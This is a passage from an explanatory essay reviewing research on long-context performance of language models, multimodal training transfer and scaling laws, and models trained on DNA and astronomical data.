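| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 85.9% (256K) | 68.1% (1M) |
| GPT-5.5 | GraphWalks, parents | 90.1% (256K) | 58.5% (1M) |
| GPT-5.5 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 73.7% (256K) | 45.4% (1M) |

Comparisons along a row are more reliable than comparisons between companies, because the GPT-5.5 scores are OpenAI's own, while Anthropic corrected an ambiguity in the scoring and reworded the breadth-first question for its models. The longest problems also exceed the limit on Anthropic's public service, so outsiders can't repeat those runs.

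When the input grows to a million tokens, Mythos 5 loses 2.5 points on the parents questions and almost 12 on the breadth-first questions, where its shortfall from a perfect score more than doubles. A model's effective context is therefore longer for tasks that need a single search than for tasks that need a chain of searches.

In September 2026 Anthropic changed how it tests long context. The only long-context test in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is ProgramBench, in which the model receives a finished program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small utilities to the database system SQLite. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, against 86.3% for Fable 5. Anthropic argues that the test is close to how people use the model. Some runs fill the whole million-token window, but the company doesn't break the score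 down by length, so the result can't show how much longer inputs reduce performance.

OOLONG, a benchmark from late 2025, requires a model to use every part of the input. In one type of task, the model gets a list of thousands of short questions, each trivial to read on its own. It has to decide whether each one is about a person, a place, a number or something else, and then report the most common type. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens.

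*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton and the trading firm Jane Street, is the most thorough recent study. It tested 30 models on 12 sets of tasks with inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Six sets involve "state tracking", which means working out how things stand after a long series of changes. In the cups task, a ball starts under cup 1. If someone swaps cups 1 and 2, then cups 2 and 3, the ball ends up under cup 3. A patient person could follow any number of swaps while remembering only the current position of each ball.

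At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and other leading models were nearly perfect at recalling facts. But on the cup task, a similar task with piles of coins, and a simulated stock exchange, they often did no better than simple strategies such as guessing. Even rare errors add up over a long chain of steps. If a model handles each swap correctly 99.99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the answer, it will be right 99% of the time after 100 swaps but only 37% after 10,000.

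Yen and colleagues also held reasoning models to a tight limit of about 16,000 extra tokens for thinking. If describing a swap takes a dozen tokens, the longest inputs contain over 40,000 swaps, which leaves less than half a token of reasoning for each. One Qwen model, working on a shorter input, copied out the swaps one by one and ran out of tokens at the 817th. Doubling the allowance to 32,000 tokens didn't help at the input lengths where the researchers tried it.

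Yen and colleagues also told the models not to solve these tasks with code, although a program of a few lines would track the cups perfectly. They wanted to know what models can do unaided, because many real situations are too messy to program. That's a fair reason, but an AI system at work can usually use a computer. The result is good evidence of a weakness in the models and weaker evidence of what such a system could do.

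Factors other than length also make these tasks hard. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder. Several leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on the easier versions, but every model's scores collapsed as the difficulty rose.

### Learning a skill from the input

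The best-known demonstration of learning from a long context used Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea. Almost no Kalamang exists online, so a model can't have learned much of it in training. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a linguist's grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and about 400 sentences with translations. The model translated English sentences into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

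Later the same year, Seth Aycock and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam separated the grammar book's example sentences from its explanations to see which helped smaller models. Almost all the benefit came from the examples, while the explanations added very little. A conventional translation program trained on the same examples did about as well. This weakens the conclusion many readers had drawn, that the earlier model had learned a language from a grammar book as a linguist might. Grammatical information was more useful for narrower tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was well formed.

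Translating a new language from a few hundred examples is still impressive after Aycock's result, but language models had been picking up patterns from examples since GPT-3. Reading a general rule and applying it to new cases would have been closer to how a person uses a textbook, and the Kalamang experiment gives little evidence that the model did this.

CL-bench, published in February 2026, tests more directly whether models can apply written rules. For example, a model might read the laws of an invented country and then decide a case under them. The ten models in the first round solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Those models are now well behind the leaders. Yen and colleagues note that CL-bench can't easily be extended to longer inputs, so it measures learning from text more than the effect of length.

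The other six sets of tasks in *LEAPS* test how well a model learns from examples in a long input. In one, the model is given a long record of games by a top chess player and has to predict the next move in an unfinished game, from a position the player has never faced. More games give more information about the player's style, so a model that learns well should predict better as the input grows.

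Some of the stronger models improved at moderate lengths but then got worse. At 512,000 tokens, many leading models barely beat simple strategies, especially at forecasting markets. Nobody forecasts markets well, so the low market scores don't mean much on their own. The decline matters more, because the models performed worse with more evidence. In one market task with 128,000 tokens of input, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B inferred from two examples that the answer was always the last number in the list, and ignored everything else.

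Models with only pretraining often did better on *LEAPS* than versions of the same models that were later trained in step-by-step reasoning. The largest gaps were about one standard deviation. Some current training methods seem to teach models to spell out a rule when they would do better to rely on a general impression of the data. If that's right, developers could remove part of the weakness by changing how they train models.

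### Why scores fall with length

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, discuss three causes.

First, models get little training on relationships between distant parts of a text. Most documents are short, and even a document that fills the window contains far fewer distant pairs of tokens than close ones. The share of pairs separated by at least a fraction x of the text's length is about (1 − x)², so a quarter of pairs are more than half the window apart, and only 1% are more than nine tenths apart. Mohsin and colleagues report that in one large collection of web text, with windows of 2,048 tokens, fewer than 20% of pairs were in the upper half of the distance range. They also prove that the expected adjustment to a connection during training is at most proportional to how often that connection matters. Attention between very distant positions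 therefore stays close to its random starting point.

Attention also spreads over more tokens as the input grows. Suppose one relevant token has a matching score of s, and each of the other N − 1 tokens has a score of 0. The share of attention that goes to the relevant token is

e^s / (e^s + N − 1)

If every other token scores 0, a token with a score of 6.9 receives half of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens. The same score receives only 0.1% in a context of a million tokens, where the token would need a score of 13.8 to receive half.

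The third cause is the way a transformer represents position. Most current models rotate parts of each query and key, at different speeds, by angles that depend on the token's position. The difference between two tokens' angles encodes the distance between them. At long distances the contributions of the different parts largely cancel out, so the match between query and key depends mostly on content. If an input is longer than any in training, some of the angles will also be new to the model.

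Remedies can help test these explanations. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares several on NoLiMa. Without a remedy, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000, keeping 47% of its score. With STRING, a technique that relabels distant positions with nearer ones that the model knows well from training, it scored 38.0% and 26.7%, keeping 70%. The paper's own method, which adjusts the position signal to suit the question, raised the scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, but the model still kept only 52%. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, no method scored above 8.3% at 32,000 tokens. Position is clearly part of the problem, at least in small models, but correcting for it leaves much of the decline.

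A model can also answer wrongly either because it never found the evidence or because it found the evidence but couldn't use it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) separates these failures by making models quote the hidden sentence as well as answer the question. In one version, a second planted sentence contradicts common knowledge, which reveals when a model is answering from memory. The paper concludes that finding the evidence is harder than using it.

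Difficulty finding the relevant evidence can't fully explain why models do worse with longer inputs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes models that could recite all the relevant evidence but still did worse at mathematics, question answering and code as the input grew. Performance fell even when the filler was blank space, when the researchers blocked all attention to the filler, and when the evidence came immediately before the question. Neither attention to irrelevant tokens nor distance between the evidence and the question can explain all of these losses, so there are probably causes that haven't been identified.

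### An engineering problem or a lasting limit?

Amodei called the decline an engineering problem that developers could solve by training on longer inputs and finding room for the cache. Mohsin and colleagues instead call the shrinking of effective context below the advertised length a "mathematical necessity".

Their proofs don't support such a strong claim, because each depends on a condition that developers can change. The training proof assumes that long-range examples are rare, but developers choose the training data. The attention proof assumes that the relevant token's score stays fixed as the input grows, but the same mathematics shows that the score only has to rise with the logarithm of the length. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million therefore only doubles the required score. Under the position proof, a good match in content can make up for a weak position signal. Mohsin and colleagues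 list remedies for each of these problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on MRCR less than a year after their paper appeared, which suggests that some such remedies work.

In the experiments reported in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), however, longer training windows improved performance up to a point and then reduced it. The decline tended to begin when the training window was about 15 to 32 times the average length of the test items. A developer who trains a model for million-token work might therefore make it worse at short questions, although training on a mixture of lengths might avoid this.

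The case for a lasting limit is stronger in tasks like the cups. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many dependent steps before it has to write something down. More training can't change the number of layers. This limits a model that has to answer at once, but a model that can write out its steps or run a program can avoid the limit. The evidence on finding facts fits Amodei's view well. For chains of reasoning over a million tokens, his view is still a prediction, though the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 on the breadth-first questions supports it. The claim of lasting limits would become more plausible if, over several generations of models, scores kept rising at short lengths but not at a million tokens.

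### Ways round a long context

Another approach is to keep most of the material out of the window, as retrieval does. *You don't need long context* (2026) distinguishes a task with a long input from a long context. In the *UNREAL* experiments, models that read a selection of passages did better than models that read everything, whatever the size of the selection. Shortening the text without regard to the question works much less well. In the comparison of remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, deleting words that a program rated as unimportant lowered the score on one question-answering test from 86.4% to 56.2% at 4,000 tokens.

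Recursive language models, which Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab of MIT proposed in late 2025, let the model decide how to divide the material. The input is stored as a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code to search it, cut it up and call fresh copies of itself on the pieces. On the OOLONG list of questions, it can have copies classify a few dozen lines each and then add up the results with code. The method raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG from 44% to 56.5%. On a harder version, where the answer depends on pairs of entries, the score rose from almost zero to 58. The weights were the same in both conditions, so GPT-5 could already handle the pieces but lacked a way to organise the work.

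Training during use puts the material into the model's weights instead. In December 2025, a research group including Arnuv Tandon and Yu Sun reported results for models with 3 billion weights that keep learning to predict the next token as they process text. As the context grew, their predictions improved as much as those of an ordinary transformer with full attention, and at 128,000 tokens they ran 2.7 times as fast. But they were far worse at finding facts planted in the text. Compressing the input usually causes this kind of loss, so the method may work better alongside a context window than as a replacement for one.

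Companies now combine long context windows with notes. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave its coding tool Codex a new way to preserve and retrieve earlier material when the window fills up. Older models relied on summaries. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and improves its work using its own notes. These accounts are the companies' descriptions of their own products, not results from controlled tests.

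If notes worked perfectly, a longer context window would add nothing. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.8 the same 42 long tasks with a window of either 200,000 or 1 million tokens. Both versions could save files and progress notes. The version with the longer window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

Few experiments test so directly whether more context improves results, because the model, tasks and tools were the same and only the length of the context window differed. A window five times as long gave a modest, steady lead of about five points, which shrank slightly as the work went on. The result gives no evidence that the longer window allowed a different kind of thinking, although 12 hours may be too short for one to appear.

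### Information that never reaches the model

In all these tests, the researchers made sure that the input contained the answer, which is often not the case in real work. Qiu (2026) argues in *Context Scaling* that many failures of AI systems at work happen because the information a task depends on never reached the model in usable form.

Qiu, a computer scientist at Fudan University, separates four kinds of failure, which Patel's video editing can illustrate. First, the information may be unavailable, as when nobody has recorded why Patel rejected a clip. Second, important detail may be lost before it reaches the model, as when software samples one frame a second and misses a raised eyebrow. Third, the software may leave the information out of the window or bury it among other material. Fourth, the model may receive the information intact and fail to use it. Most of the tests above measure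 only the fourth kind. A longer window can help with the third, because less has to be left out, but in the first case, Qiu writes, the missing file or sensor reading "remains unreachable however large the prompt".

To measure how much this matters, Qiu defines the value of a context c compared with a baseline b as

V(c; b) = E[U | c] − E[U | b]

where U is how well the task turns out and E is the average over many attempts. Researchers would hold the model and its thinking time fixed, vary only the effort spent on gathering and storing information, and see how much the results improve. Qiu predicts that as models get better, clever ways of selecting and formatting the input will often lose value, because the models will cope without them. Effort spent on obtaining current or private information should keep its value. Qiu also accepts that if such effort turned out to bring no gain in controlled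 comparisons, there would be little reason to pursue it as a separate programme.

*Context Scaling* is a position paper with no experiments of its own. Its central point is almost true by definition, since no system can use information it doesn't have. It is still unclear how often missing information is the real obstacle. Qiu regards programming as a favourable case, partly because automatic tests easily show whether better information helped. In negotiation, creative work and mental-health support, even a real gain would be hard to confirm. An AI system can also ask for the information it lacks, as Amodei suggested, but only if it has permission and somebody can put the answer into words.

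Qiu's method could test whether models struggle to choose clips for Patel because they lack information. One copy of a model would get a context window full of additional transcripts, and another would get the same number of tokens of rejected cuts with Patel's reasons for rejecting them. If the second copy chose much better clips, the obstacle would be the lack of a record of Patel's decisions rather than the size of the window.

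## Training experiments with images, sound and video

Adding pictures, sound or video to the training data changes the model itself, whereas a longer context window only changes what a finished model can read. The added data might make the model better at thinking in general, or only better at handling those kinds of input. Either could raise its scores on picture questions, so the useful scores are those on text-only tasks.

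*Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (2024) notes that few papers introducing a multimodal model had tested it on language alone. It also warns that learning about pictures might reduce a model's language ability, because the same limited set of weights has to serve both.

### What the comparison holds equal

Researchers comparing a text-only model with a matching multimodal model have to choose whether to hold compute or the amount of text equal. Suppose the text-only model trains on 100 billion tokens. With equal compute, the multimodal model might train on 80 billion text tokens and 20 billion image tokens. A tie on text tasks would then mean that the image tokens helped as much as the text tokens they replaced, which would be remarkable. With equal text, the multimodal model trains on all 100 billion text tokens plus 20 billion image tokens, using a fifth more compute.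 A tie then shows only that the images did no harm. In the main ties reported in 2026, researchers held the amount of text equal, so the results support only this weaker conclusion.

The cheapest way to build a multimodal model is to take a finished language model, attach a vision encoder and train the combination on captioned pictures. This works well but makes a poor experiment, because researchers can't tell afterwards which abilities came from the pictures and which the language model already had. Those who study transfer therefore prefer "native" models, which are trained on text and images together from the start.

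For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 native multimodal models with roughly 0.3 billion to 4 billion active parameters. The usual training mix was 45% captioned images, 45% web documents containing both text and images, and 10% plain text. They also took a language model already trained on over 2 trillion tokens and continued its training on multimodal data. The native models matched it on captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but might need up to a trillion to match it on plain text and mixed documents.

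Some of the native models had a separate vision encoder ("late fusion"), and others fed patches of the image almost directly into the main network ("early fusion"). The two designs reached about the same error for the same compute, but early fusion trained faster and used less memory. After further training, the 1.5-billion-parameter models averaged 47.6% on visual questions with early fusion and 46.8% with late fusion. So developers can do without the separate encoders that Benjamin Spiegel objected to, but removing them hasn't made models much more capable.

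Adding modalities late in training can also damage what the model already knows. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, continued training an 8.3-billion-parameter text model on a mix that was only one-fifth text. The model's error on text jumped and did not settle. When the mix was four-fifths text, the model behaved as they had predicted.

### Competition and synergy

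The first scaling law for mixed data came from Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. They ran over 250 experiments on text, code, speech, images, molecules written as strings, and captioned or transcribed versions of the images and speech. The models had between 8 million and 30 billion parameters. For two kinds of data mixed half and half, their law is

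L₁₂ = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L₁ and L₂ are the errors of separate models trained on one kind each, N is the number of parameters and D the total number of tokens. The constant C is the synergy, the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms are the competition, which arises because one network has to learn both from limited parameters and limited data. Competition shrinks as N and D grow, while C stays the same. If C is larger than the two competition terms together, the mixed model beats the average of the separate ones.

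For speech and text, the law predicted that this would happen with the least compute at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 50 billion tokens, and it crossed that threshold. They also observed the competition during training. In one 2.7-billion-parameter run, progress on speech stopped for about 15,000 steps before resuming, and such pauses became rarer in larger models.

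This is evidence that scale can turn competition into synergy. But L₁₂ is an average over both kinds of data, so a large gain on speech could hide a small loss on text. Shukor and colleagues' law has a similar limitation. Their models' average error fell by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, close to the published rate for the text-only GPT-3. This shows that multimodal models improve with scale about as steadily as language models do, but because the comparison is with other people's text-only models, it doesn't show whether the pictures helped with the text.

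Khandelwal and colleagues fitted a separate law for each modality, using 268 runs with up to 8.3 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens. In their law, other data change the effective amount of text:

effective text tokens = text tokens × e^(v × share of other data)

For images v is −0.558, so images reduce the value of the text. In a mix of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images cancel out the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens. By the same law, they also reduce the network parameters available for text by about 4%. The estimated effect of audio on text was too unstable to distinguish from zero. In three tests on larger runs, including one with 12.6 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, eight of the law's nine predictions were within 2.6% of the observed error.

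### Does seeing help with text?

Another large experiment, *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), gave a more favourable result. The team trained a 2.3-billion-parameter model on 520 billion tokens of text, and similar models on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On ordinary web text, the model that also trained on raw video did slightly better than the text-only model, and the one that also trained on captioned images did worst. On a less familiar collection of notes, all the models trained on mixed data did slightly worse than the text-only model.

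Tong and colleagues attribute the damage to the captions rather than the images. Caption text differs from ordinary web text, and the collections that differed most from web text did the most damage. This may explain much of the disagreement with Khandelwal and colleagues, whose images all had captions.

The networks also differed in design. Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token on its own. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found that this separation reduces competition between the two, while sharing the attention layers encourages synergy. Khandelwal and colleagues used a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts, and found that text and images used the same experts. In the runs where Tong and colleagues used a mixture of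 experts, most experts specialised in one modality. At a budget of 10²¹ operations, their best multimodal models did about as well as text-only ones. Measured by perplexity, where lower is better, the multimodal model was slightly ahead among ordinary networks (13.3 against 13.6) and slightly behind among mixtures of experts (12.3 against 12.0).

The clearest evidence that adding images takes extra compute comes from *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. They trained every model on 250 billion text tokens and added up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. At every size up to 3 billion active parameters, average scores on 16 text benchmarks were about the same with and without the multimodal data. But to match the text-only model's error in predicting text, the multimodal models needed 4.7% more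 total compute with one multimodal token for every ten text tokens, and 16.9% more with three. At equal compute, they would therefore be slightly worse at predicting text.

Spatial reasoning was the one notable exception to the level scores. Wu and colleagues tested the models on text-only questions about routes through mazes and positions on maps, and the models that had trained on images did better. The difference was marginal at 71 million and 128 million parameters but grew steadily up to 3 billion. Spatial reasoning was one of 16 benchmarks, so even a five-point gain there would have raised the average by only 0.3 points.

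This is the best evidence so far that training on images can improve reasoning, but the experiment didn't control for the extra text that came with the images. The image-trained models also received captions and the text around the pictures, and some of this must have described where things were. Training a third set of models on the same captions and documents, with the pictures removed, would show how much the pictures contributed. It would also test Chalmers's prediction that a new modality helps only through the information it carries and the convenience of its format.

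*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) makes it more plausible that vision is responsible. The researchers identified patterns of internal activity linked to vision and language, then removed them while the models worked on text alone. This made the models worse at spatial problems but not at logical ones, so they were using something vision-related to reason about space in words. But in some models, multimodal training had only strengthened a pattern that was already there.

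Language seems to help vision more than vision helps language. When Tong and colleagues added text to a fixed amount of visual training, image generation improved consistently. They also found that 20 billion tokens of visual questions plus 80 billion of general text, video or captioned images prepared a model for visual questions better than 100 billion tokens of visual questions alone. When they trained models to predict what a moving robot's camera would see next, adding general video helped more than adding the same amount of navigation data.

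### Visual ability from text alone

If language helps vision this much, a good deal of visual ability may not come from images at all. Han, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025). They trained language models of 340 million to 13 billion parameters on text only, then joined a vision encoder to each and gave it a modest amount of visual training. This consisted of 1 million captioned images followed by 3.5 million instruction examples, about 2 million of which involved images. Because the visual training was always the same, differences in visual skill had to come from the text.

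In models with 3 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens of text, visual scores rose until code, mathematics and science made up about 75% of the text. The models also needed text describing how things look, but only a little. The best mix, with about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description, averaged 32.7% across 16 visual benchmarks. The worst mix in that search scored 30.7%, so the effect is consistent but small.

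Han and colleagues found that a model's ability to reason about a picture, as in a geometry problem, depended mostly on the text used in training, and the pattern was nearly identical with three different vision encoders. Perception, such as reading small print in a photograph, depended more on the encoder and the visual training.

A result from a later stage of training supports the same conclusion. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports what happened when models that handle text, images and sound were trained on text-only reasoning problems. One of them, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, improved on all nine tests of reasoning about sound and video. Two other models gained 5.09 and 3.21 points on average. The text-only training reduced the models' perceptual accuracy somewhat, but a small amount of training on real sound and video prevented most of that loss.

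Some of this apparent transfer may be guesswork. The wording of many visual questions gives the answer away, and Han and colleagues show that models can exploit this. Ma and Narayanan (2026) estimate in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* that in VQA-v2, a widely used collection of questions about photographs, the question alone supplied about 89% of the information their model could use. A better language model will score higher on a test like that even if it is no better at interpreting images.

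These results weaken the scaling argument but don't refute it. If models learn to reason mainly from text, adding images won't improve their general reasoning much. However, a model that already reasons well needs relatively little visual data to apply that reasoning to pictures, so one general model could plausibly add many modalities without much extra data.

### Do all models learn the same picture of the world?

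One explanation for transfer is that text and images describe the same world, so any good enough model of either learns much the same thing. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models grow, their internal representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

To measure how similarly a vision model and a language model represent the same things, researchers give photographs to the vision model and their captions to the language model. For each photograph, they list the others that the vision model represents most similarly, then do the same for its caption in the language model. The alignment score is the average overlap between the two lists. With 1,000 photographs and lists of 20, the overlap for unrelated models would be about 2% by chance. If it is 20%, both models probably group things in a similar way, for example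 by putting harbours near beaches. Huh and colleagues found higher alignment scores between larger vision and language models.

However, the trend is very weak under CKA, which compares the whole pattern of similarities instead of the nearest neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points this out, and Huh and colleagues had reported it themselves. The choice of test photographs and captions also affects how similar two models look.

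A more serious criticism is that size alone can inflate the scores. Wider networks tend to score higher even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers to choose from when they report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) corrected for both effects. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which items are near neighbours. The paper therefore proposes a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that representations converge on these neighbour relationships.

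*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) concludes that models converge in structure rather than geometry. They seem to agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. The original hypothesis implied that the distances should match too, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes, but the neighbour measure did not test this. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that even real agreement between models would not show they had found a single underlying reality. They might share a spurious correlation. Some of the agreement may also reflect what people find worth mentioning, because captions are human descriptions of the pictures.

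Full convergence, in which text and images lead to the same model of the world, would explain why a text model learns to use images so quickly. But it would mean that a system with enough text would gain little from images except speed. The case for superintelligence through new modalities is therefore stronger if models do not fully converge, because each modality can then contribute something the others don't.

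### Video when text runs out

Another argument for video doesn't depend on transfer. Tong and colleagues write that good text is close to running out, while vast amounts of video remain almost unused. If models improve with more data, video could keep them improving.

YouTube has long said that people upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, or about 260 million hours a year. At Google's rate of 263 tokens per second of video, a year of uploads would be about 250 trillion tokens, roughly eight times the 30 trillion tokens of text in LeCun's typical training set. The usable amount is much smaller, because the uploads include copies, still images with music, and material that developers have no right to use. Even the million hours that Meta used for V-JEPA 2 would be less than a trillion tokens at that rate.

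However, a video token isn't a substitute for a text token. In Khandelwal and colleagues' scaling law for text, doubling the text reduces the part of the error that comes from limited data by about a fifth. When Tong and colleagues doubled their data by adding video, their model's perplexity on text hardly changed. For performance on text, a visual token therefore seems to be worth between minus half a text token, as in Khandelwal and colleagues' mix with captioned images, and slightly more than zero.

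Visual data help much more with visual skills, and large models may need a lot of them. Tong and colleagues found that in ordinary networks, the ideal amount of visual data grows faster with model size than the ideal amount of text. The ideal ratio of visual data to text is 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and 51 times as high at a trillion. The difference in growth rates is smaller for mixture-of-experts models.

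Training on the same images again quickly becomes less useful. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass over image data is worth 63% as much as fresh data, a third pass 23% and a fifth pass 3%. This makes unseen video valuable, though they studied still images and left long video for later work.

Training a model on images also uses compute that developers could spend on text. Khandelwal and colleagues consider a 120-billion-parameter model with a budget of 15 trillion tokens and enough text to fill it. If text, vision and audio matter equally, the best mix under their law includes only 9.7 trillion tokens of text, with repeated images and sound making up the rest. A company that mainly wanted a model to be better at mathematics or programming would choose a different mix. Video is a good way to make up for a shortage of data about how things look and move, but there is little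 evidence yet that it could keep general reasoning improving once text ran out.

### Would transfer appear in larger models?

All these experiments are small by commercial standards. The largest runs by Aghajanyan, Tong, Khandelwal, Wu and their colleagues each took about 5 × 10²¹ to 9 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵, more than a thousand times as many. It might therefore be that vision helps with reasoning in general, but only in models larger than any in the published comparisons.

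There is some reason to take this possibility seriously. The benefit for spatial reasoning was almost absent in the smallest models and grew with size, and speech and text stopped competing at around 30 billion parameters. Ma and Narayanan also found a sharp threshold in a toy problem. Their networks saw four handwritten digits, heard four spoken ones and had to give a four-digit answer. The last digit of the answer depended on the sum of a seen digit and a heard one, so neither helped alone. The networks guessed that digit at random until they had trained on at least about 2,900 matched pairs, with about 40,000 presentations in total, including repeats. Unmatched pictures and recordings didn't help with that digit, however many there were. A researcher who had stopped at 2,000 pairs would have concluded that the networks couldn't combine sight and sound. But these networks were tiny and,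 unlike a written logic puzzle, their task required both sight and sound.

The scaling laws can't settle the matter, because the form of each one assumes an answer. In Aghajanyan and colleagues' law, competition fades and synergy stays constant, so any two kinds of data with some synergy will eventually help each other on average. In Khandelwal and colleagues' law, v has the same value at every scale, so images that interfere with text in a small model will still interfere in a huge one, although the effect on the error shrinks. Wu and colleagues' estimate of the extra compute assumes that the percentage stays the same as models grow. The laws can all fit small models well and still give different predictions for a model a thousand times larger.

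A large AI company could test whether training on images helps a model solve written problems. It would need to train a text-only version of a leading multimodal model with the same compute, and preferably another version on the captions without the pictures, then compare all three on mathematics, code and unfamiliar written problems. It should repeat the comparison after reinforcement learning, because a model might need practice before it can use what it has seen to solve a written problem, and Tong and colleagues, for example, studied only pretraining. But each extra version would cost about as much as the original, and Khandelwal and colleagues point out that companies treat the details of their multimodal training as trade secrets.

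## Models trained on data people cannot sense

Data that nobody perceives directly is a better test than images, sound and video of Jacob Steinhardt's argument that unfamiliar data would give models new intuitions. People see and hear for themselves, and have written down much of what they notice. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (Liang, 2026) lists examples such as wireless signals that let a computer see through walls, gas sensors that pick up the compounds behind smells, and the structures of proteins. DNA and the light of distant galaxies make good cases because researchers have trained large models on each and published detailed results.

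### A model of DNA

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, fungi, plants, animals and other forms of life. DNA has four letters and each becomes one token, so a token carries at most 2 bits. The context window holds a million letters, about a three-thousandth of a human genome. Evo 2 learned by predicting the next letter, without labels for what any stretch of DNA does.

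To judge a mutation, researchers compare two probabilities:

score = log P(sequence with the mutation) − log P(original sequence)

Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so they are rare in living things and the model gives them a low probability. A very negative score therefore suggests that the mutation is harmful.

The researchers tested these scores on ClinVar, a database of human mutations and their effects on health. For single-letter changes in DNA that codes for proteins, Evo 2 came fourth, behind AlphaMissense and two other specialised programs. It came first for coding changes that insert or delete letters, which AlphaMissense can't assess, and for changes in non-coding DNA, which makes up 98% of the human genome according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*. Its main advantage over earlier programs is therefore the range of mutations it can assess.

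A classifier trained on Evo 2's internal activity did better on BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations cause breast cancer. Given one coding mutation that disables the gene and one that does not, it ranked them correctly 94% of the time, more often than AlphaMissense and the other programs in the comparison. But unlike most of those programs, it had been trained on other BRCA1 mutations.

Longer context helped Evo 2 interpret its data in at least one case. Most organisms use three different three-letter "words" of DNA to mark the end of a gene. Ciliates, which are single-celled, use only one of them. Evo 2 needed 4,000 to 8,000 letters of surrounding DNA to recognise that a sequence followed the ciliate rule.

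### A model of stars and galaxies

*AION-1* (Parker, Lanusse and colleagues, 2025) combines 39 kinds of data on more than 200 million stars, galaxies and quasars. The data include images taken through several colour filters, spectra (the brightness of an object at each wavelength) and single measurements such as a galaxy's size.

Small separate networks turn all this into tokens. A 96-by-96-pixel image becomes a 24-by-24 grid of 576 tokens, and a spectrum of up to 8,704 points becomes 273 tokens. A single measurement becomes one token, which stands for one of 1,024 ranges of values, each covering about the same number of objects. During training, the software hides some of an object's tokens and the model predicts them from others, so it has to learn how a galaxy's image relates to its spectrum.

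AION-1 is most useful when labelled examples are scarce. Parker and colleagues had about 8,000 galaxies that volunteers had sorted into ten shapes. A small classifier on top of AION-1 classified 87.2% of the test galaxies correctly, compared with 80.0% for a network trained from scratch on the same images. ZooBot, a specialist program already trained on about 300,000 galaxy images, scored 89.6%. With only 100 to 1,000 labels, AION-1 reached 80%, while the network trained from scratch stayed below 70%.

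With plenty of labels, specialist networks mostly caught up with AION-1. AION-1 explained 64% of the variation in how fast galaxies form stars using their images and brightness, and a specialist did equally well using the images alone. Another specialist explained slightly more of the variation in stars' iron content, 95% against AION-1's 94%.

Parker and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that scaling up models or adding more kinds of data will keep improving them. The largest version of AION-1 has ten times as many parameters as the smallest, but it scored only 2.5 points higher on galaxy shapes and did slightly worse on several measurements of stars. Adding a large survey of stars to the training data increased the model's error on galaxy images. The two kinds of data competed for the network's capacity, even though they are far more alike than pictures and text.

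### Looking for concepts people lacked

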